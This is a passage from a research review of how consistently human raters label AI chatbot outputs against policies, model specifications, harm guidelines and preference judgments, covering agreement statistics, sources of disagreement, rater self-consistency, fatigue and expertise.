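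The raters agreed on the handling of the request in 84% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.69, but they agreed on policy compliance in only 65%. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they then met to discuss what compliance meant. They decided to count a conversation as compliant if the final outcome was what the policy required, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Each rater then judged policy compliance again alone.

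Clearing up one ambiguity raised the two raters' agreement to 74%, but they disagreed about 31 of the 120 conversations, and kappa was still only 0.306. Both raters were now calling more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

In this study, the same raters answered every question about the same conversations, so differences in rater skill or in the difficulty of the material cannot explain why agreement was so much lower on compliance than on the handling of the request. The two questions partly overlap, though. An agent handles some requests correctly by refusing them, so raters needed the policy to answer both.

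The two raters were Im and a colleague at the same company, which if anything makes their disagreement more striking. But Im chose the conversations partly based on how automatic evaluators had disagreed about them, so they may have been harder than average. With only two raters, the result could also reflect one person's unusual reading of the policy.

Raters can disagree even when they judge one rule at a time. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used individual statements from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Three raters from the crowdsourcing site Prolific each judged whether 60 chatbot responses complied with the relevant statement. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023, so two of the pairs agreed about as often as chance would predict.

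Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of violations, which tends to lower kappa. The sample was also too small to measure agreement about rare violations with any precision. If two raters each flagged six of the 60 responses and had one in common, their kappa would be 0.07. With two in common, it would be 0.26. A single response could therefore account for most of the difference between the best pair and the others.

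Some individual statements in the Model Spec contain several rules. Under the one on imminent harm, models had to try to prevent the harm, but also avoid advice that could injure someone if it were wrong, and offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. In one test prompt, a user whose friend was lying unconscious beside a pool asked for detailed CPR instructions. Three chatbots gave instructions, and all the AI judges marked these responses as violations. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the statement's wording too narrowly. A human rater could defend either label, because two of the statement's requirements conflict in this case.

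Agreement was much higher in two 2026 studies that asked narrower questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against a code meant to stop them from encouraging users to depend on them emotionally. For example, the code forbids chatbots from inventing a personal life or flattering users without being asked. Each rater saw a message, a chatbot's response and one requirement, and decided whether the response broke that requirement. In a first study of 90 responses, each judged by two raters, agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.76.

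A second study used 20 new responses for each of nine requirements, and its overall kappa was almost the same, at 0.73. Kappa was 0.90 on whether a response made up personal details and 0.47 on whether it imitated human speech to seem more like a person. With only 20 responses per requirement, raters disagreed on one response in the first case and five in the second, so the ranking of the requirements is not very reliable. It is still plausible that people find made-up personal details easier to recognise than imitated human speech.

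Glass and Miron (2026), in *COMPORCA*, asked whether a response delivered what the user had requested, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They wanted to find refusals and other non-answers in a large collection of training data. Glass labelled 450 examples, and a volunteer new to the project also labelled 150 of them after 15 minutes of coaching and some time alone with the codebook. The two disagreed about five, which gives 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.93.

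### Whether the number of rules explains the gap

The table below compares the figures. The chance column is calculated from the percentages and kappas, and it shows how far an uneven mix of labels could explain a low kappa.

| What the raters decided | Items | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent comply with the airline's or shop's policy? (second attempt) | 120 | 74% | 63% | 0.31 |
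| Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly? | 120 | 84% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Does the response break this one requirement? (first study) | 90 | 89% | 54% | 0.76 |
| Does the response break this one requirement? (second study) | 180 | 87% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Does the response deliver what the user asked for? | 150 | 97% | 50% | 0.93 |

The mix of labels explains some of the gap. If compliant and non-compliant conversations had been equally common in Im's study, 74% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.48, still well below the figures for the narrower questions.

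The number of rules a rater has to consider is an obvious possible cause of the remaining disagreement. With more rules, raters may forget clauses, overlook them or stop checking before they reach the end. Even when they check every rule, if they occasionally disagree about each one, a guideline with more rules gives them more chances to disagree about at least one.

The second effect could be large. In Huang and colleagues' second study, agreement on the nine requirements ranged from 75% to 95%. If disagreements about different requirements were unrelated, two raters would agree on all nine for only 27% of responses. This figure overstates the disagreement, because the researchers chose responses to queries that could trigger the requirement being judged, and most responses raise no doubt about most rules. But it shows that raters who apply each rule fairly consistently can still disagree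 often when they apply all the rules together.

Asking raters about one clause at a time should help those who forget or skip clauses. It would do much less about disagreements that build up from clause to clause, because the developer still has to combine all the answers into one label. Reducing those disagreements would take clearer wording in the clauses raters disagree about most.

None of this proves that the number of rules is responsible, because the studies also differ in almost everything else. Im's raters had to follow long conversations and a log of database changes, while the others mostly read a single exchange. Businesses write service policies to tell staff what to do, and may leave much to their judgement. But Huang and colleagues had rewritten their rubrics repeatedly until an AI judge's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement, which probably removed many ambiguities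 before their raters saw the text. In Glass and Miron's study, one of the two raters had written the codebook.

Some results count against the view that longer guidelines lower agreement. Ahmed and colleagues' raters applied one statement at a time and agreed hardly better than chance, although the small sample makes that weak evidence. Glass and Miron's codebook is a stronger counterexample. It contains 13 rulings on edge cases, such as what to do when a response opens with a disclaimer and then answers anyway, or when a passage doesn't contain the answer the user wants. Raters had to consider all 13 at once and still almost always agreed.

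The difference may be that all of that codebook's rulings help to answer the same question. A rater who recognises the type of case can read off the label, and seldom has to weigh one ruling against another. A service policy or a model specification covers many separate questions, and its clauses can conflict. The number of clauses may therefore matter less than how many apply to a typical item and whether those clauses conflict. That would also fit the earlier experiment in which a detailed guideline greatly improved agreement about hate speech, since all its detail helped to define one thing.

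Researchers could use Huang and colleagues' material to test directly whether extra rules make raters less consistent on each requirement. One group of raters could judge each response against a single requirement, and another could judge the same responses against all nine, recording a separate answer for each. If the second group agreed less about a given requirement, the extra rules must have reduced consistency. If both groups agreed equally well about each requirement, any drop in agreement on the overall verdict would come only from small disagreements adding up across requirements.

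### Agreement in preference data

Agreement in early preference datasets was modest. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group whose labels were not used for training agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers found that they agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons for their helpful and harmless data. If each of the two responses is preferred about half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. The disagreement partly reflects differences in taste, since both companies left much of the meaning of "harmful" to their raters.

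More recent figures for AI outputs mostly concern single responses or conversations, and none of the 2025 and 2026 studies in this section asked raters to choose between two responses. Im's policy question comes closest to what a preference rater does under a long guideline, and its agreement rates of 65% and 74% happen to fall in the same range as the early preference data. Preference labelling may well be harder, because the rater has to apply the guideline twice and, when both responses break a rule, decide which breach is worse. However, a comparison removes the problem that divided the legal teams, because two raters who draw the line in different places can still agree on which response is further over it.

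## Analyses of what raters did when they departed from the rules

A few studies have re-examined disputed items to find out why raters chose different labels, and their conclusions differ considerably. In one, document reviewers disagreed mostly because they had made clear mistakes, while in another, people comparing chatbot responses disagreed mostly because their tastes differed.

### Plain errors in legal review

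Barnett and Godjevac thought their legal teams disagreed because relevance comes in degrees. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, expected to find the same cause when they examined disputed documents from the 2009 TREC Legal Track. For the track, law students and contract lawyers had labelled about 7,000 documents on each of seven topics. Competing teams could appeal against any label, and the senior lawyer who had written the topic's guideline gave the final ruling. The teams appealed against nearly 3,000 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them.

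Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 overturned labels of each kind from each topic, about 620 in all. One of them reread each document against the guideline and judged it clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable.

| First reviewer's label | First reviewer clearly wrong | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

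Many of the errors were hard to excuse. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reproduces an email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. A reviewer had marked it non-responsive, although the topic covered shredding documents. The classification of another email, which teased a colleague for watching "that manly Monday night Football", was arguable because the football guideline excluded jokes unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and a weekly broadcast might or might not count.

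The percentages cover only overturned labels. Grossman and Cormack believe that each stage of selection favoured controversial documents, but teams also had most reason to appeal when a label was obviously wrong. Plain errors may therefore be less common among disagreements in general than among overturned labels.

A more basic objection is that whoever decides what counts as a clear error is also interpreting the guideline. The article does not mention any attempt to hide the senior lawyers' rulings during the main rereading. Cormack had competed in the exercise, and both researchers helped run the Legal Track, whose scores depended on those rulings. They acknowledge that they were not independent.

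Their own data partly support the objection. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the topic on destroying documents, apparently the one Webber's students later worked on. Cormack reviewed 100 of Grossman's rulings and considered one wrong and nine arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier labels, and repeated five rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable. Of the nine that Cormack had found arguable, Grossman now found eight clear. Even the guideline's author and a close collaborator disagreed about which documents were arguable. But these were the ten most doubtful of the 100 cases, so most of the plain errors were probably real.

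Grossman and Cormack also showed that disagreement is poor evidence that a question has no right answer. They asked eleven e-discovery specialists to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 letter T's were taller than they were wide. Every T's height differed from its width by more than 5%. Agreement between pairs of specialists ranged from 12% to 100%, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. In two pairs, both specialists gave identical answers, but all four were wrong about roughly a third of the T's.

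### Four raters and a 300-line guideline

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of long guidelines. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, whose AI security platform uses such guidelines, and they argue that AI models should do the labelling, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

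Each category of harmful content has its own guideline, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Raters must check, in order, for a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse, and flag a conversation only if all three are present. Much of the rest is definitions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

Four raters used the full guidelines to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of these raters with three AI models that had the same documents. They counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

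| Category | Split votes among raters, per 1,000 conversations | Split votes among AI models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The raters' figures correspond to 118, 17 and 9 conversations, so the gap between people and models on harassment is only two or three conversations. The 17 split votes are also more serious than they look, because error rates elsewhere in the paper imply that only about 40 of the 392 conversations were harassment, and most of the others were probably easy to rule out.

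Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the raters disagreed with most of the models about intent. They describe two habits among the raters. First, raters treated the categories as mutually exclusive, although each guideline requires a separate yes-or-no decision. For example, they labelled a conversation as financial harm and therefore not as non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda connect this habit with Bayerl and Paul's finding that agreement falls as the number of categories grows. Second, raters reacted to surface signs of harm without following the decision steps. For example, two of the four raters flagged a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although it named no real target and so failed the first step.

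The paper does not give the number of cases behind each habit, and nobody asked the raters for their reasons. These gaps matter most for non-violent crime, where many of the split votes concerned piracy. Three of the four raters did not flag the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and the paper counts 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to a feeling that piracy isn't really crime, since the guideline lists piracy as covered. But one of the guideline's edge-case rulings treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information, and a careful rater could extend that to films. The models also seem to have left some of these requests unflagged. If most raters did not flag any of the 100, models that flagged every one would have disagreed with them at least 100 times, but the paper reports only 91 disagreements.

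One unsettled question, how to label piracy, may account for most of the 118 split votes. Without the piracy cases, raters might have been nearly as consistent on non-violent crime as on the other categories.

Sometimes the raters' departures exposed a fault in the guideline. The first harassment guideline missed 26 conversations, 23 of which all four raters had flagged. Most of the 26 contained requests for invented defamatory claims about named politicians, and the guideline excluded political criticism of public figures. Later versions missed fewer such cases. Berlin and Swanda treated the raters' shared intuition here as a reason to revise the rules, but treated similar intuitions in the 91 cases as failures to follow the rules.

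One study also compared AI models' labels on real ChatGPT conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000. With the full guidelines, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold. Harmful conversations are rare in this data, so most of these labels were easy. In a sample of the remaining disagreements among three leading models, the models had usually relied on different clauses of the same guideline. One clause might cover slurs, for instance, while another exempts educational uses, and having the full guideline does not settle which takes priority.

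### Whether memory is to blame

Berlin and Swanda argue that such detailed guidelines exceed a rater's working memory, the information a person can keep in mind while using it, and that raters therefore fall back on intuition. They cite research that puts the limit at about four items. However, they did not measure memory, record how often raters consulted the guidelines, or give other raters a shorter version. They also concede that they cannot tell whether the models did better because they applied the rules more consistently or because they had the full text available for every decision.

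Laboratory research makes the explanation plausible. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning*, participants who did a memory task while sorting sounds into categories were slower and less accurate. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes earlier findings that people with greater working memory capacity learn categories better overall. But studies conflict on whether capacity affects how much people rely on rules rather than remembered examples.

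Raters can also depart from a rule that is easy to remember. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments in which participants received one rule that always worked, along with examples of it. They still misclassified some new items because those items resembled the examples. A single rule is unlikely to overload anyone's memory, so shortening a guideline would probably not prevent this kind of error. Worked examples could even cause some of these errors, if raters match a new item to the most similar example instead of applying the rule.

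### Taste and surface features in preference data

Most disagreements over preference pairs look less like mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs. MultiPref had four raters for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 had three to five for each of 12,000. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters favoured opposite responses in 39% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

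The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten possible causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
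| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of the model's limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that these disagreements mostly reflect personal preference rather than rater error. They inferred the causes from the response pairs without asking the raters, so a difference in length, for example, may not be why a rater chose one response over the other. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

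This does not contradict Grossman and Cormack. MultiPref's raters chose the response they preferred, and HelpSteer2's scored each response's overall helpfulness. On matters such as length they were therefore largely giving their own views, whereas the document reviewers had a guideline to apply.

Reward models trained on the data scored the two responses almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed on a winner. For one model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, the average difference in score was 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

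Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in scores could identify a disputed pair. On their measure of how well a model separated disputed from agreed pairs, where 0.5 is chance, the standard reward models got 0.40 to 0.49, and models designed to predict a range of scores for each response got 0.55 to 0.65. A large difference in a standard reward model's scores therefore doesn't show that the raters agreed.

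People on average favour longer responses, although individuals disagree about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings from late 2023, when 1,396 people scored 29,347 responses on a 100-point scale. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which AI model had written them. Of the twelve features they measured, length best predicted the score. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points.

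People also perceived longer responses as more factual. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information a response contained, had almost no relation to perceived factuality. A confident tone may also mislead raters. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

These results don't prove that raters used length as a shortcut. They had no long guideline to follow, and half the responses were 57 words or shorter, so a longer one may often have been more useful. Length also had less effect on the choices of people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, which suggests that part of the effect was real preference. When both responses came from the same AI model, the measured features predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for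 guessing.

### Answering an easier question

A rater who takes length as a sign of accuracy, or a violent phrase as proof of harassment, may be answering an easier question than the one in the guideline. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. In his Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman (2002) explains that people asked to judge one attribute may instead judge a related one that comes to mind more readily, usually without noticing. For example, people asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily they can think of one that ended quickly.

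Kahneman describes a strict test of whether people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, which puts each question to a separate group. Participants read a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The sketch was unreliable and best fitted the less popular fields, so a sensible estimate of likelihood would have relied mainly on how many students each field had. Yet the two groups' average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

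Researchers could test labelling in the same way. One group would apply the health guideline to a set of preference pairs, while another would simply say which response was more helpful. The pairs would have to be edge cases, like the one about the thirteen-month-old, where the response that best follows the guideline is not the more helpful one. If the two groups' answers matched, the first group would probably be judging helpfulness instead of compliance. Röttger and colleagues used a similar design with hate speech, and found that raters given a short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as raters giving their own opinions.

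Substitution differs from carelessness and from reasoned disagreement with a rule in ways that researchers can check:

| Check | Carelessness | Substitution | Reasoned disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way do the wrong labels lean? | No particular way | Towards the answer to the easier question | Towards a reading or principle the rater can explain |
| What happens if the rater sees the item again? | The label often changes | The label usually stays the same | The label usually stays the same |
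| What happens if someone points out the relevant clause? | The rater corrects the label | The rater corrects the label | The rater defends the label |

The last row follows from Kahneman's account. People who substitute an easier question still mean to answer the original one, and they adjust or drop their first answer when they notice the swap.

None of the studies of disputed labels made all three checks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined the direction of departures. It used data in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot responded safely in 350 conversations. For each person, the researchers fitted a few simple rules that reproduced that person's labels, such as "unsafe if the user does this and the chatbot does that", and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels.

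Some raters consistently marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved harmfully, even when the chatbot had responded safely. They were judging the whole exchange instead of only the response, as the task required. This could be substitution or a misreading of the instructions. Others objected when a chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover those cases, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the policy. They do not report how many raters showed each pattern. With only 350 conversations per person, some of the fitted rules may also match the labels by chance.

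Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked the raters themselves. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses about mental health, with detailed scoring instructions on the screen. On the scale for how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limitations, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

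In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague accepted any response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a principled disagreement, and the stricter psychiatrist did argue that a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or what help they can get.

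Searching for one reminder is also easier than judging how well a response explains its limits, and psychiatrists who did it for that reason would have given the same scores. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists could have come up with their reasons afterwards. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which is another sign that the psychiatrists substituted an easier judgement. Jafari and colleagues think they were relying on an overall impression of risk, though the two scores could also rise together for good reason.

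A follow-up could ask the strict psychiatrist to score responses that fully explain the chatbot's limits but never state that it is an AI. If the psychiatrist gave these a 2 and defended the score after rereading the scale, that would point to a real disagreement about the standard. If the psychiatrist raised the scores on rereading, they had probably been checking for the AI reminder instead of making the harder judgement.

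## Repeat ratings, fatigue and expertise

Showing raters the same item twice helps separate slips from fixed habits, but few projects do it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

### How often raters change their answers

Abercrombie and colleagues then tested self-consistency with crowd workers in the United States. Thirty people started, and 16 finished two rounds of labelling two weeks apart. Each round had 50 items from each of four tasks and used the original projects' instructions.

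| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters changed their answers about a quarter of the time. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. An ordinary sample would probably produce fewer changes, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Edge cases in a long guideline are likely to resemble these harder items.

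Self-consistency limits how often two raters can agree. Suppose two raters understand a guideline identically, and each gives an item their usual label 85% of the time and the opposite label 15% of the time. One of them labelling an item twice will give matching labels with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. The two raters will also agree with each other 74.5% of the time, although they have no difference of opinion. If their usual labels differ on 16 items in every 100, agreement falls to

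0.84 × 74.5% + 0.16 × 25.5% = 66.7%

where 25.5% is the chance that they match on an item despite having opposite usual labels.

The result equals the table's overall figure for different raters. The example is simplified, since two of the tasks had three labels and people are surer of some items than others, but the limit applies generally. If raters' answers vary independently from one occasion to the next, two raters cannot be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. Of the 33 points of disagreement between different raters, about 26 would therefore remain even if all raters had the same tendencies. A clearer guideline could still reduce those 26 points if the existing wording caused raters to change their answers.

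Repeat ratings can measure instability, but a study by Abercrombie and colleagues suggests they don't reliably show its cause. The team had hoped to use them to learn why people disagree. Steady raters who disagree with one another might hold different views, while unsteady raters might be struggling with an ambiguous item. Two language researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relationship with the ratings. The two also barely agreed with each other on some tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

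Preference labels may be no steadier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for the 46 pairs in which they had first called one response much better, and 59% for the 29 in which they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers left slight preferences out when they built and tested their reward model.

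These participants were choosing the response they would rather receive, so they had no guidelines to forget or misread. Comparing two responses evidently causes some instability even before guidelines make the task harder. Raters may not notice this instability either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they failed to detect that researchers had swapped their choices, which suggests that people checking their own labels would miss many errors.

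Raters have repeated some other judgements of AI responses more consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that raters were highly self-consistent when judging how similar two responses were, even with the order reversed the second time. But different raters' scores for similarity of meaning had a correlation of only 0.445, so self-consistent raters can still disagree with one another. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people assess the contributions of 50 research papers twice, section by section. Their rankings of the sections were very stable but their exact scores were less so, which is some evidence for using comparisons rather than scores.

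### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might respond by discarding the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They used AI models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater on each theme with at least five prompts:

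inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of that rater's scores

The random groups contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for prompts on one theme are no more alike than their scores for random prompts.

However, prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. Under the invented health guideline, for example, repeating the packet dose of paracetamol is fine for an adult but forbidden for a thirteen-month-old. A rater who has forgotten clause 3 will score the two cases alike and look more consistent than one who remembers it and scores them far apart. A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove the raters who apply exceptions correctly.

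Filtering also has a smaller effect than the paper's abstract suggests. The 13-point shift it reports in average harm ratings is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.5 points.

Something similar may apply to the 18.6% of prompts whose majority verdict flipped. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% combines these counts, excluding the less consistent half flipped about 11% of verdicts.

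Filtering out the less consistent raters also makes the labels stricter, because those raters were more lenient. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who scores every prompt on a serious theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary. But if the leniency is a considered view, filtering discards it. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering is less likely to remove an entire social group, though it could still remove lenient people from every group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

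In prescriptive labelling, only a minority of raters may read a clause correctly. Testing raters on edge cases that the guideline's writers have already labelled would therefore be safer than removing raters whose labels differ from the majority's.

Repeating identical items also avoids the problem with themes. In PRISM, a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common such swings are. The paper's wider estimates for PRISM do not show this either, because they range from 20% to 55% and include pairs with different responses.

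### Shifts, months and tired raters

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) tested whether long hours make raters less reliable. Its 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test with a detailed scoring rubric. They worked under four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in continuous time on one task. The researchers already had "true" scores for 5,446 of the answers, so they could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

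Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more productive, more accurate and more consistent. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. Overall accuracy was high, so longer schedules seem to have made capable raters somewhat worse but left their scores usable.

Over much longer periods, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no decline. They followed crowd workers on three image tasks for between three and nine months. For those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy at the start and end was:

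| Task | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about a picture | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. But descriptions became slightly more repetitive, a sign of routine that accuracy doesn't measure.

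These results conflict less than they seem to. Hata and colleagues compared early and late work across each person's whole time on a task, so a drop in quality at the end of each evening would barely show. Their workers also chose their own hours and could stop when tired. Each batch took three or four minutes and had no complicated rubric. People who found the work tiring may have left before completing 100 tasks, and in a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, those who fell below the required quality tended to quit. A preference rater working a fixed shift under a long guideline is more like a TOEFL rater than one of Hata's workers.

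Agreement can also fall steeply over a few weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling without much thought.

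Fatigue is only one explanation. The later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread their work over more days. Kappa was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases alike. The students may also have been sitting together and talking. The paper describes them as working independently, but three people are unlikely to reach the same tweet within a minute hundreds of times unless they are working through the tweets together. If they were talking, the early kappas were too high as a measure of independent agreement, and some of the decline came from the students working apart.

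The students had a written rule that factual statements about bad events were neutral and explicitly evaluative language was negative. Even so, pairs of students split between negative and neutral 1,448 times, more than three times as often as between any other two labels. The researchers point out that political tweets in Setswana are often indirect or ironic. A rule about explicit language does not clearly settle those cases, however alert the rater is.

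Direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling is scarce. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose a winner, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used the paper's proposed method. These figures are weak evidence because each method had only five raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for distortions caused by changes in a rater's state during the work.

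Some projects use speed as a warning sign. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tracked how long raters took over 60 pairs of stories, and kept the data of one unusually fast rater partly because the pace was steady. But a steady pace gives limited reassurance. In the Setswana project, agreement fell most sharply after the students' speed had levelled off, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

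### Knowing the subject and knowing the guideline

Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject or practice in applying the guideline. In the surgical-image experiment, the professionals made far fewer severe errors than the crowd workers, and they were experienced labellers rather than surgeons. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses for Jafari and colleagues had years of clinical training but only a 90-minute session on the scoring instructions.

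The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight scales. Jafari and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from rater differences and error. For a single psychiatrist's scores, it ranged from 0.087, on how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, on active listening. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlations only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

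The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning ADHD. In interviews, one said they first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third cared most about cultural context. Clinical training had given each of them a considered standard, and they did not adopt a shared one after 90 minutes with the scoring instructions.

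Doctors agree more when the question has an answer they can check. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to judge AI answers to exam-style questions. Each physician saw a reference answer and had a guideline with clinical examples and rulings on edge cases. For instance, an answer could differ from the reference in wording or detail, but was incorrect if it left out necessary information or was too vague to judge. The physicians did not discuss the task or calibrate their judgements, yet the average kappa between pairs was 0.61 on the 200 questions that all ten rated.

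The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large, and the physicians had the same medical knowledge for both judgements. They had criteria and a reference answer when judging correctness, but only their own impressions when judging difficulty.

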